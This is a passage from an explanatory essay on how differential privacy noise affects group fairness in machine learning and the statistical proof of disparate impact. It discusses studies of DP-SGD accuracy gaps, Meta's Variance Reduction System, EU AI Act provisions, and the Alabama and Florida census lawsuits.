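| ACS Employment: people with and without difficulty seeing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| CelebA: gender from faces, with and without glasses | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| MNIST: digits 2 and 8, with most 8s removed | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

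On the sixth data set, LSAC, the accuracy gap was about 2 points for both the ordinary model and the private model with reused settings. The paper reports a gap of 9.2 points for the tuned model but also counts this as an improvement, so the figure is probably a misprint. Tuning raised overall accuracy on every data set but removed the extra accuracy gap only on Compas.

Demelius and colleagues also tested a method that shrinks all gradients by the same factor, such as 12 in the example. With tuning, it reduced the gap on MNIST to 25.6 points, still almost three times the ordinary model's gap. It did not significantly change the accuracy gap on the four non-image data sets.

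### Why the studies disagree

The studies partly disagree because they measure different things. On the Adult dataset, private training with reused settings widened the accuracy gap but not the AUC gap, which stayed at just under 5 points. AUC depends on how a model ranks people, while accuracy also depends on where the cutoff falls. A study that reports only AUC can therefore miss a wider accuracy gap in the same model.

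Tuning helps most when poor settings caused the problem. On Compas, it raised the private model's accuracy from 55% to 65%, about the same as the ordinary model's, so little accuracy loss remained to be spread unequally across groups. On MNIST, the tuned private model was still 6 points less accurate than the ordinary one, and the rare 8s lost much more accuracy than the 2s. Tuning for overall accuracy does little to protect a small group, because a loss of 20 points for 1% of people lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

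The accuracy gap between groups also depends on the amount of noise. *Privacy at a Price* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found that the gap first widens as noise increases, then shrinks towards zero, because with enough noise a model does little better than guessing for any group. Two studies with different values of epsilon could therefore find opposite effects, and a small gap at a very low epsilon may only mean that the model performs poorly for every group.

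In the same experiments on Adult, the gap started to widen at an epsilon of about 1 with a cap of 10, but only at about 0.1 with a cap of 1. A lower cap does not necessarily hurt group B more, because the program adds noise in proportion to the cap. In the two-group example, every gradient is already longer than the cap of 1, so lowering the cap to 0.1 would reduce both groups' contributions and the noise to a tenth of their size, which has the same effect as taking smaller steps.

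### Can a private model be exactly fair?

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that differential privacy sometimes makes exactly equal error rates impossible, even for a program that knows everything about the population. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a mistake in their proof but proved a stronger result. If a training program satisfies strict differential privacy (δ = 0) and guarantees a fair model for every population, it can only produce models that give everyone the same answer. This holds for any finite epsilon, even if the error rates only have to be roughly equal.

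The proof starts from the definition of differential privacy. If the program could produce a certain lending model from one data set but never from a neighbouring one, a positive probability would have to be no more than e^ε times zero, which is impossible. A series of small changes can turn any data set into any other, so the program can produce the same models from every data set. Each possible model must therefore be fair for every population.

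Any model that approves some people and rejects others is unfair for some population. Suppose it rejects type X applicants in group A and approves type Y applicants in group B. If group A contains only type X and group B only type Y, the model rejects all of group A and approves all of group B, even if nearly everyone in group A would repay and nearly everyone in group B would default. Only a model that gives everyone the same answer avoids this problem.

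This result is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. A lender needs a model that is fair to the people it serves, not to every imaginable population. The theorem's fairness condition also excludes any program with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an unfair model. The theorem doesn't directly cover DP-SGD, because its δ is above zero. Exact fairness causes some of the difficulty by itself. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, even without a privacy requirement, accepting exactly the same share of qualified people from each group can make a model useless for some populations.

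Approximate guarantees allow much more. Cummings and colleagues also gave an efficient method that is private, useful and approximately fair with high probability. Yao and Juarez's compatibility result requires a large enough data set and allows a δ above zero. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* offers two private methods for making error rates more equal across groups. The simpler one uses each person's group when making a decision, which the paper acknowledges could count as "disparate treatment". An employer that used it to make error rates more equal across races would face the same legal problem as one that set a different cutoff for each race.

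Very small groups remain a problem even when exact fairness is not required. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) analyses how the conflict depends on the size and frequency of groups. As Yao and Juarez explain, the paper proves that when the data contains many very rare groups, a private method cannot be accurate both overall and for those groups.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the right answer for a small group is equally likely to be yes or no, and only its k members' records reveal which. Under strict differential privacy, the probability that the model gets it right is at most

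e^(kε) / (1 + e^(kε))

With an epsilon of 0.1, the limit is about 52% for a group with one member, 73% for 10 members and 99% for 50. Halving epsilon doubles the number of members needed to reach the same limit.

### Accuracy gaps and selection rates

When the accuracy gap between groups widens, the difference in their selection rates (how often the model gives each group a positive prediction) can grow or shrink. In experiments by Demelius and colleagues, private training with reused settings widened the accuracy gap on Adult, Compas and CelebA. The difference in selection rates rose from 17.1 to 18.3 points on Adult, fell from 26.4 to 5.0 on Compas and barely changed on CelebA, from 39.9 to 39.1. The fall on Compas was hardly an improvement, because the model's overall accuracy had dropped to 55%.

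Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and 50 in each group could do it well. An ordinary model selects 45 capable people and 5 others from each group, so it is 90% accurate for both. Private training leaves the results for group A unchanged but lowers accuracy for group B to 70%. The 30 errors in group B could raise or lower its selection rate, or leave it unchanged.

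| Selected from group B | Capable people rejected | Group B's selection rate | Group A's selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 capable, 5 not | 25 | 30% | 50% |
| 35 capable, 15 not | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 45 capable, 25 not | 5 | 70% | 50% |

The accuracy gap is 20 points in every row. Group B's selection rate falls when the model wrongly rejects more people than it wrongly selects, and rises when the reverse is true. Under the four-fifths rule, the ratio of 0.6 in the first row indicates adverse impact on group B, and the ratio of 0.71 in the last row indicates adverse impact on group A. In the middle row, the selection rates are equal despite the accuracy gap.

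## How noise affects the proof of discrimination

A claimant who relies on statistics needs to know how many people in each group applied and how many were selected. Noise added to those numbers can hide a real gap or make equal treatment look unequal. In a lawsuit the claimant can ask for the exact records, so noise matters most when people are still deciding whether to sue, and when no exact records exist.

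### The hiring example with noise

Suppose the company that hired 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 44 of 200 from group B publishes the exact numbers of applicants but adds Laplace noise to each number hired. At an epsilon of 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people. An error of that size changes group A's selection rate by 1.4 percentage points and group B's by 7.1.

An analyst who knows epsilon can allow for this error by adding a second term to the usual formula for z:

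z = (a − b) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n) + (2/ε²) × (1/m² + 1/n²)]

The first term under the root accounts for chance in hiring, and the second accounts for the privacy noise. At an epsilon of 0.1, the second term is about four times as large as the first. In the table, a gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96, a value that chance alone produces one time in 20.

| Epsilon | Expected z, allowing for noise | Real gap still significant | False disparity if the analyst ignores the noise | Ratio rises to 0.8 or more |
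|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2.28 | Always | 5% | Never |
| 1 | 2.24 | 93% | 5.5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 71% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 11% | 33% | 34% |

In the fourth column, the company hires from both groups at the same underlying rate and the analyst treats the published counts as exact. At an epsilon of 0.1, the analyst would find a significant disparity in either direction a third of the time. An analyst who allows for the noise avoids this mistake but will usually miss the real gap.

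Noise can also change the result of the four-fifths rule. The true ratio in the example is 0.73, which fails the rule, but at an epsilon of 0.1 the published ratio would satisfy it about a third of the time. If the company had instead hired exactly 30% of each group, the published figures would still show group B's hiring rate below four-fifths of group A's about 15% of the time.

More data helps the claimant, but how much it helps depends on when the company adds noise. Suppose the company hires at the same rates for four years, nobody applies twice, and epsilon is 0.1. If the company adds fresh noise every year and an analyst adds up the published counts, the expected z is 2.0. If the company adds noise once, to the four-year totals, the expected z is 3.2. Each applicant has the same privacy protection either way, but the claimant's evidence is much weaker with annual noise.

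### Removing data and adding noise

*Implications of Data Anonymization on the Statistical Evidence of Disparity* (Xu and Zhang, 2022) compares two ways of anonymising records. Data removal deletes or coarsens details that could identify someone. One version, k-anonymity, requires every remaining record to match at least k − 1 others. Noise insertion adds random error, either to the records or to results calculated from them.

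They also distinguished two kinds of legal evidence. "Disparity through separation" is a gap too large for chance to explain, as in the standard deviation test from *Castaneda*. "Disparity through variation" is a gap above a certain size, however small the sample. Their main example of the second is a rule from toxic injury cases, under which a harm must be at least twice as common among people exposed to the product as among people who weren't. Discrimination law has no such threshold, but they acknowledged in a note that the four-fifths rule also depends only on the size of the gap.

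Their data covered 486,924 patients at 244 healthcare facilities in one large American state during a single quarter. They looked for differences by sex, race, ethnicity and age in how ill patients were on admission and in whether they failed to respond to treatment. A patient counted as a non-responder if the predicted risk of dying in hospital was higher midway through the stay than at admission. They controlled for insurance, cancer history and length of stay.

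Xu and Zhang then repeated the analysis after applying four methods: the rules Texas uses for its hospital data, k-anonymity, and two kinds of differentially private regression, one for each outcome. They ran each private regression 100 times at each value of epsilon.

| Method | Evidence based on significance | Evidence based on size |
|---|---|---|
| Texas rules | Hispanic patients falsely appeared less ill on admission | Some gaps grew, shrank or reversed |
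| k-anonymity | Asian patients (k = 2) and Hispanic patients (k = 5) falsely appeared to differ in how ill they were | At k = 2, the odds ratio for non-response among Asian patients fell from 2.79 to 1.52 |
| Noise, epsilon of 1 | The only significant gap in non-response disappeared in 99% of runs | Some gaps grew, shrank or reversed |

An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the hiring example, group A's selection rate is 1.36 times group B's, but the odds ratio is 1.52 in group A's favour.

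The Texas rules also remove a patient's race when a hospital has fewer than 10 patients of that race. In this data, that removed the race of every American Indian patient who had failed to respond to treatment, so nobody could test for a disparity.

Removing data can create false disparities because it makes people in a group look more alike than they are. Xu and Zhang proved that if a publisher replaces the outcomes of k similar people with their average, the standard error falls by a factor of √k. With k = 4, a gap of one standard deviation would look like a gap of two.

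Deleting unusual records can also shift a group's average. For an outcome with a long upper tail, Xu and Zhang calculate that removing the 10 most isolated records out of 100 changes the average by 45%. Their formula gives 31% with natural logarithms, which seem to be correct here. Even a 31% change could easily alter the result of a test based on the size of a disparity.

The 99% figure for noise seems surprisingly high, since the gap in the hiring example survived 93% of the time at the same epsilon. A likely reason is that the private regression has to protect estimates for seven characteristics at once, while the hiring test needs only two noisy counts. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because hospitals had recorded treatment response for about 21,000 patients, far more than the 1,200 job applicants. A claimant may therefore get stronger evidence from a few well-chosen counts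 than from a private version of a full regression, although the defendant will probably demand the regression's controls.

Better analysis cannot fully offset the effect of noise. Xu and Zhang proved an upper limit on how often any significance test can detect a real gap under differential privacy. In their example with 100 records, a test that would normally detect the gap 80% of the time could detect it only about a third of the time at an epsilon of 0.001.

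### When noise creates false disparities

Xu and Zhang conclude that noise rarely produces a false positive when the evidence is based on statistical significance. They infer that a significant result from noisy data supports a prima facie case at least as well as one from the original data. This is true only if the analysis takes the noise into account.

Statistical tests sometimes account for noise automatically. If a company adds noise to every salary in a file, the noisy salaries vary more than the real ones, so an analyst who measures their spread will calculate a larger standard error and find fewer significant gaps. But a noisy count of hires doesn't show this added variation. The usual formula treats the count as exact, even if noise has turned 44 hires into 30, and this makes false disparities common.

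Xu and Zhang state that their conclusion assumes "direct use" of the anonymised data or of a private algorithm, without further adjustment. For published counts, direct use causes the problem. An expert witness therefore needs to know epsilon and the type of noise, and a defendant could fairly object to any expert who ignored them.

The claimant has to prove the disparity first, so when both sides properly account for the noise, it helps the employer more often than the claimant, even if nobody intended that.

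### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Noise can also affect a system built to reduce disparities. In June 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that the algorithms that decide which users see housing advertisements relied partly on protected traits. The parties settled at the same time. According to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Act, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System. Meta denied any wrongdoing in the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022).

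An advertiser chooses a target audience, but Meta's software decides who in that audience sees the ad. The system compares two shares for each group. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that Meta showed to the target audience in the previous 30 days. The delivered share is the group's share of the times Meta displayed this particular ad. Meta then calculates

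variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

"Variance" here means roughly the fraction of displays that Meta would have to move between groups to make the delivered shares match the eligible shares, not the statistical measure of the same name. If women have an eligible share of 50% and a delivered share of 60%, the variance for sex is 10%.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%, but it does not store the result in its user database.

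To correct a disparity, the system changes the outcome of the auctions that decide which ad a user sees. Each ad's score in an auction is

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + ad quality

A machine learning program multiplies the bid by a number that makes the ad more or less likely to win. The program receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. If an ad has gone disproportionately to men, the program should learn to raise bids for the kinds of users who would bring the shares closer together.

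The settlement required only a certain share of housing ads to meet each variance limit. In a joint letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and Meta set targets for the share of ads with variance at or below 10% and the share at or below 5%. Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, found in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that Meta met all the targets between May and August 2024.

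| Trait and limit | Target, ads displayed at least 300 times | Result | Target, ads displayed more than 1,000 times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's own figures matched Meta's exactly. That is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta had supplied.

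#### Where the noise enters

Meta adds noise to the counts by estimated race that its system uses to adjust bids, and to those it gives the reviewer. To test the noise's effect, Guidehouse created 10 million artificial users and 10,000 artificial ads, and Meta processed them 30 times. One ad's measured variance ranged from 3.12% to 14.07%, although the ad had gone to the same people every time, so it could meet the 5% limit in one run and break the 10% limit in another. For the most stable ad, the range was only 8.25% to 8.29%.

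Across all the ads, the errors largely cancelled out. Among ads with at least 300 displays, 53.5% were within the 5% limit for race without noise, and 54.1% were with it. The noise therefore has little effect on a test of Meta's overall compliance, but it could make the evidence about a single ad unreliable.

Noise usually makes delivery look less equal than it is, because it can only make a perfectly balanced ad appear less balanced. The reverse can happen for ads with few displays in some group, because Meta raises negative counts to zero, as the Census Bureau does. Guidehouse considered this adjustment reasonable. It also found more ads just below each limit than just above it, so noise would push more ads over the limits than under them. On balance, the noise probably made Meta's results look slightly worse.

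Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, criticise Meta for leaving epsilon and the number of displays between noisy measurements out of its public documents. They write that Meta also withheld both values from the auditor, Guidehouse. This is doubtful, because Guidehouse mentions several times in its report that the parties defined the privacy parameters in an agreement of 6 January 2023. But neither the joint letter to the court, filed three days later, nor Guidehouse's discussion of the noise includes epsilon.

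Outsiders therefore cannot add the correct noise term to their own calculations. If researchers find a disparity that Meta's figures do not show, Meta can attribute the difference to noise, and the researchers cannot check that explanation. Publishing epsilon would largely solve this problem without revealing anything about a user.

### Who pays for more equal delivery

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which activates the system, and once without the label. They used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, because Meta can reject real housing ads that lack the label. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. They drew the target audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of women and men.

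In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of them it fell below 5%. The change for sex was smaller, mainly because variance was already under 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons.

The method behind these figures was partly circular. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that used the system, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The circularity probably did not distort the result much, because the estimate (42% Black and 58% white) was close to the makeup of the accounts Meta had matched to the voter records (43% and 57%).

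Delivery became more equal, but across all 36 comparisons, ads that used the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less often. This is called levelling down, because the gap narrows without giving anyone better access. A renter from the disadvantaged group gains little from a smaller gap if fewer people in the group see the ad.

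The settlement's measure allows this because it counts displays rather than people. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal delivery by sex. The targets also give every ad the same weight, however many times it is displayed. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all displays. If housing ads are similar, Meta could in theory meet the 81% target for race while leaving most displays uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not report that it did so.

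They also tried splitting the $20 equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with a separate campaign for each group. This generally reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did, which suggests that Meta could equalise delivery more cheaply. But separate budgets use race openly, so an advertiser or platform that adopted them could face a disparate treatment claim.

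Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the company would extend the system to employment and credit ads. The settlement did not require this or set any targets for it. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a housing ad, about 43% to 44% of its displays went to Black users. With an employment or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. They tested only one ad this way, but the result suggests that the voluntary version changed who saw ads much less than the housing version did.

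### Collecting group data to test for bias

Meta had to estimate race because it does not ask users for it. Many European companies are in a similar position, partly because EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data about race, health, religion and other sensitive traits, though not sex or age.

As an exception, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allows the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

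The hiring example shows how a provider might meet the first condition. At an epsilon of 0.1, a careful analyst would miss the gap about nine times in ten, which is a good reason to use exact data. That reason is much weaker at an epsilon of 1. The other conditions could disadvantage claimants, because a provider that deletes its data on time may have nothing left to disclose when a rejected applicant sues.

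In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so the 2024 text may not be the current rule.

Companies can also collect group data without learning any individual's answer. In randomised response, each person's device sends the true group with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the wrong group otherwise. At an epsilon of 1, 73% of the answers are true. No single answer reveals much, but an analyst who knows this rate can estimate the totals. Google's RAPPOR system, which Xu and Zhang mention, also protects data during collection.

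The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, has examined designs that combine differential privacy with federated statistics. In a federated design, each device calculates its contribution to the statistics and sends only that, so the raw data never leave the device. If the devices also encrypt their contributions so that the company sees only the total, each device can add far less noise.

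Without that encryption, much of the evidence is lost. If all 1,200 applicants in the hiring example used randomised response at an epsilon of 1, the selection rates of the two reported groups would be about 29.5% and 27.2%, because each reported group would include many people who belong to the other. The expected z would be 0.83, compared with 2.24 if the company held the true groups and added noise only to the published counts. The company would need between seven and eight times as many applicants to restore the original z of 2.28. That may be practical for a platform with millions of users, but not for most employers. A court could not order the company to produce the exact data later, because the company would never have held it.

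## Whether unequal error from noise counts as a disparate impact

No court appears to have decided whether unequal error from privacy noise is a disparate impact. The plaintiffs in the two closest cases, both over the 2020 census, did not make that claim. A claimant would have the best chance against an employer or lender whose model, trained with privacy noise, selects a protected group at a lower rate. A claim against an agency that only publishes noisy figures would be much harder to win, because the claimant might be unable to find a statute that covers the agency or to show who lost what.

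### One person's data and a comparison of groups

Differential privacy is a guarantee about one person's data, while disparate impact compares groups. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018) places the two ideas in a grid.

| | Compare people as they are | Change one input and hold the rest fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Disparate impact | Disparate treatment |
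| Privacy | Limits on what an observer can learn about someone | Differential privacy |

Datta and colleagues treat differential privacy as closer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact. An analyst can test for differential privacy or disparate treatment by changing one fact about a person and checking whether the result changes. Their version of disparate impact leaves out intent, justification and legal exceptions, so it covers only the gap in outcomes that starts a claim.

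A program can therefore satisfy differential privacy and still produce a large gap between groups. Suppose a bank trains a lending model on 100,000 past loans with a small epsilon. The model associates some postcodes with more defaults, and it approves 70% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B. No single past borrower had much influence on the model, so the bank has kept its privacy promise, but group B has a strong prima facie case of disparate impact. A bank that approved everyone and published their names would have no gap in approvals but would violate its applicants' privacy.

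Differential privacy gives everyone the same guarantee, but the noise reduces accuracy more for small groups. If changing one record can change a probability by a factor of at most e^ε, changing k records can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). At an epsilon of 0.1, that limit is about 7 for a group of 20 people, so readers can learn fairly little about the group as a whole from the published figures. For 2,000 people, the limit is so large that it guarantees the group almost no protection. An agency can truthfully reply that it treats every record alike, but Duke Power also applied its diploma requirement to everyone, and the Supreme Court still found the requirement unlawful in Griggs v. Duke Power.

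### The two census lawsuits

Alabama, a congressman and two voters sued the Commerce Department and the Census Bureau in March 2021, five months before the Bureau released the figures that states use to draw districts. The State of Alabama (2021) relied on test data in which the Bureau had added noise to the 2010 census. In that data, 60 places in Alabama lost their entire Black voting-age population. Pell City, where one of the voters lived, gained 84 adults overall but lost 90 Black adults.

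The other voter, William Green, is Black, and the complaint alleged that his vote was at risk because the errors were larger in minority communities. Sixteen states supported the suit and predicted that the distortion would harm rural areas and racial minorities most, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sixteen states support Alabama in suit challenging Census Bureau's data privacy technique*.

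A disparate impact claim could begin with facts like these, but Alabama used them to support other claims. It argued that census law entitled states to accurate counts, that the Bureau had adopted noise without following proper procedure, and that noise would violate the constitutional rule of one person, one vote. That rule requires districts to have nearly equal populations and protects voters in overpopulated districts regardless of race.

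Some of the complaint's evidence did not fit that rule. The test data raised the population of Haleyville, the congressman's hometown, by 1%. The complaint treated this as a threat to his vote. But if a state draws districts with equal published populations, a district with an inflated count contains fewer real people than the others, so each vote there counts for slightly more.

In June 2021 three federal judges refused to stop the Census Bureau from using noise. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2021) held that Alabama could not sue under a 1997 law on statistical methods in the census. The congressman and the voters could sue under that law, but they lacked standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Nobody yet knew whether noise would leave their votes "diluted (or enhanced, or affected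 at all)". The judges noted that small places had tended to gain people in the test data.

The court said the three might return once the Bureau released the final figures. Instead, the claimants asked it to dismiss the rest of the case, and it did so on 9 September, four weeks after the release, according to the American Redistricting Project's *Case Summary*.

Two Republican groups in Florida and their presidents filed the second suit four years later. The University of South Florida College Republicans' *Amended Complaint* (2025) challenged both noise and imputation, the Bureau's practice of estimating how many people live at addresses where it could not get an answer. The complaint cited research finding that the noise caused larger errors for rural and non-white populations. In one example, a block with three Hispanic residents might appear to have none or six.

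Again, the claimants did not use this research to argue that the noise was discriminatory. They argued that it violated the Constitution's requirement of an "actual Enumeration" and the statutes on census methods. They also argued that it distorted the number of congressional seats each state received. This last claim was weak because the Bureau had added no noise to the states' total populations.

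The court dismissed the suit on 3 February 2026 because the claimants had missed a four-year deadline. The four years began no later than 12 August 2021, and the claimants sued on 15 September 2025, about a month too late. The court let them revise the complaint, and two weeks later they filed a version that focused on imputation.

That version also failed, on 7 July. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Opinion & Order* (2026), the claimants had not shown that imputation caused Florida's undercount or that a new count would lead anyone to correct the alleged harm, and their claims were still too late.

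The claimants have appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* presents only the questions of whether the claimants have standing to challenge imputation and whether they sued in time. The Court appears not to have acted on the appeal by early December, and even a win for the claimants would probably not settle anything about noise.

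Together, the two suits leave a fairly narrow period for challenging census noise. The injury may be too speculative before the Bureau publishes its figures, and a claim under the 1997 law is too late four years after publication.

### Which defendants a statute covers

Title VII covers an employer's hiring model however the developer trained it, and the statute has no exception for privacy. A rejected applicant can challenge the whole model, even if the employer argues that adding noise is an engineering choice and not an employment practice. The Fair Housing Act covers a mortgage lender's model in much the same way. Someone refused a credit card would first have to persuade the court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still allows disparate impact claims.

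Finding a statute that covers the Census Bureau as a publisher of statistics is much harder. Title VII applies to the Bureau only as an employer. Title VI applies to programmes that receive federal money, and the Bureau is part of the federal government, not a recipient of its grants. A state statistical agency may well be a recipient, but private claimants cannot sue it under Title VI over effects alone. The Constitution applies to both agencies, but a constitutional claim requires discriminatory intent, and an agency's knowledge that noise does more damage to small counts is not enough to prove it.

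A claimant's best reply is probably *Louis v. SafeRent*, in which the judge let a housing claim proceed against a company that supplied a score but did not choose tenants. If a housing programme automatically refuses help to any area whose published count is below a cutoff, the agency that supplies the count has as much influence over the result as SafeRent allegedly had.

The comparison has limits, because SafeRent designed its score for landlords' decisions about particular applicants, while a census has thousands of uses that the Bureau does not control. A court would probably consider the housing programme a more natural defendant than the Bureau. The Voting Rights Act applies to states that draw districts from noisy figures, but since *Callais*, claimants challenging those districts under the Act have had to establish a strong inference of discriminatory intent.

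British law may reach further. The Equality Act forbids indirect discrimination in the exercise of public functions, and a claimant could at least argue that publishing official statistics is a public function.

### Whether a risk of error is a harm

Noise can make errors more common in one group without changing that group's selection rate. The earlier example of a benefit with a cutoff uses an epsilon of 0.1. It has 200 small places, which need a count of 100 to qualify. Half of them have a true count of 110 and half have 90. It also has 200 large places, which need a count of 1,000. Half of those have a true count of 1,100 and half have 900.

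| | Qualify on exact counts | Qualify on noisy counts | Wrongly lose | Wrongly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small places | 100 of 200 | About 100 of 200 | About 18 | About 18 |
| Large places | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | Almost none | Almost none |

If most members of group B live in the small places, a defendant can argue that the group as a whole has lost nothing. Half the places of each size still qualify, and the usual measures of disparate impact compare selection rates, not errors.

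The claimant can answer that a benefit wrongly given to one town does not help the people who wrongly lost it in another. *Connecticut v. Teal* gives this view some support because the majority refused to let the promotion of some Black employees make up for an exam that had excluded others. However, the claimants in *Teal* had already shown a gap in pass rates. The ruling prevents an employer from excusing a disparity by offsetting it at a later stage, but it does not establish that unequal error is a disparity.

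A claimant would do better to compare only the places that truly qualify. About 82% of the small ones keep the benefit, compared with nearly all of the large ones. *Hazelwood* supports a similar approach in employment, where a claimant can compare an employer's hires with qualified people instead of everyone.

This choice can determine whether a private hiring model passes the four-fifths rule. In one version of the earlier example, the model selects 50 of 100 applicants from each group, so the ratio of selection rates is 1 and the model passes. But it selects 45 of the 50 capable applicants in group A and only 35 of the 50 in group B. The ratio of those rates, 70% to 90%, is 0.78, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

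A defendant would object that this comparison leaves out the people who gained from the errors, and that the law protects equal opportunity for applicants generally. The claimant also has to know which applicants were capable, and employers rarely learn this about people they reject. The claimant's argument still seems sound where the qualification is easy to verify, because someone who meets the stated requirement has a stronger complaint about losing a place than someone who does not. But no American court appears to have accepted an accuracy gap alone as enough to establish a disparate impact.

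The claimant has a stronger case if errors also change the selection rate. Suppose a benefit has two conditions, and noise causes an independent error on each 18% of the time. If 100 of 200 places meet both conditions and the rest meet neither, only about 70 will qualify after noise is added. But if 50 places meet both, 50 meet neither, 50 meet only the first and 50 meet only the second, the errors balance and about 50 still qualify. The claimant therefore needs to know how many places narrowly qualify and how many narrowly miss, as well as how much noise the agency added.

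### Small groups and protected groups

Noise distorts small counts more than large ones, regardless of who is counted. It is as likely to push a white farming community of 110 people below a cutoff of 100 as a Black community of the same size. A defendant can therefore argue that any disadvantage comes from small numbers, not race.

Noise that distorts small numbers for every group can still have a disparate impact on a protected one. Duke Power's diploma rule excluded everyone without a diploma, including white people, and disparate impact law exists for neutral practices like this. But the claimant must show that the small numbers involve members of the protected group often enough to matter.

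Suppose 60% of group B's eligible people live in small places, compared with 20% of group A's. Eligible people in small places have an 18% risk of losing a benefit, and those elsewhere have no risk.

| | Lose the benefit | Keep the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | About 4% | About 96% |
| Group B | About 11% | About 89% |

Group B loses the benefit three times as often, yet the ratio of the shares who keep it is 0.92, well above four-fifths. A significance test might help the claimant, but only if it treats each place as one event, because a single draw of noise decides the result for everyone who lives there. An expert who counted 110 residents of one town as independent pieces of evidence would greatly exaggerate the strength of the case.

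Some evidence suggests that small numbers and ethnicity coincide in the census. Kenny and colleagues found larger errors for Hispanic and multiracial people, but they also found them under the older swapping method. In Alabama's test data, the count of Black adults fell to zero in some places, but the Census Bureau used much less noise in the final figures. Neither finding proves that members of those groups lost a benefit more often than others did.

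The rule for providing election materials in minority languages is directly tied to ethnicity, because officials count speakers of a particular language. But English speakers do not need those materials, so the claimant has no majority selection rate for comparison. The claimant could instead compare two minorities, such as speakers of a Native American language in small communities and Spanish speakers in large counties. The claimant would then need to show that the smaller language group more often lost help it qualified for.

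An agency cannot avoid every possible group disparity. Datta and colleagues note that a known impossibility result for privacy also rules out a guarantee of no disparate impact across arbitrary subpopulations. For example, if a bank rejects any loan applicants, someone can define the rejected applicants as a group, and that group's selection rate is zero. Discrimination statutes avoid this problem by protecting only people who share certain traits. Residents of small towns are not a protected group, so the claimant has to connect them to one.

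### What to compare the noisy figures with

Anyone who claims that noise made a group worse off has to specify the baseline. For a small place with a true count of 110 and a cutoff of 100, the same result can be a loss compared with one baseline and a gain compared with another.

| Baseline | Chance of qualifying without noise | Chance with noise | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact published count | 100% | 82% | Loss |
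| The agency's previous privacy method | Depends on its errors | 82% | Unclear |
| No published count, and no benefit without one | 0% | 82% | Gain |

The claimant will want the exact count, because comparing it with the published count shows how much error the noise added. An agency can reply that it could never have published exact figures, since the law requires it to protect people's answers. That reply bears on whether the noise was justified, but the loss still occurred.

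Alabama used swapping, the previous method, as one of its baselines. Noise clearly made block populations less accurate than swapping had, but the evidence that it made racial counts less accurate is much weaker. Comparing noise with swapping therefore helps a claimant who needs accurate figures on race less than one who needs accurate totals.

The third baseline has become more realistic. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reports that a federal order now bans the Census Bureau from using noise to protect its statistics, and that the Bureau may publish less data as a result. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials have conceded the ban will make some data impossible to publish. A small community might prefer an unreliable figure to none, particularly if a programme ignores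 places without a published figure.

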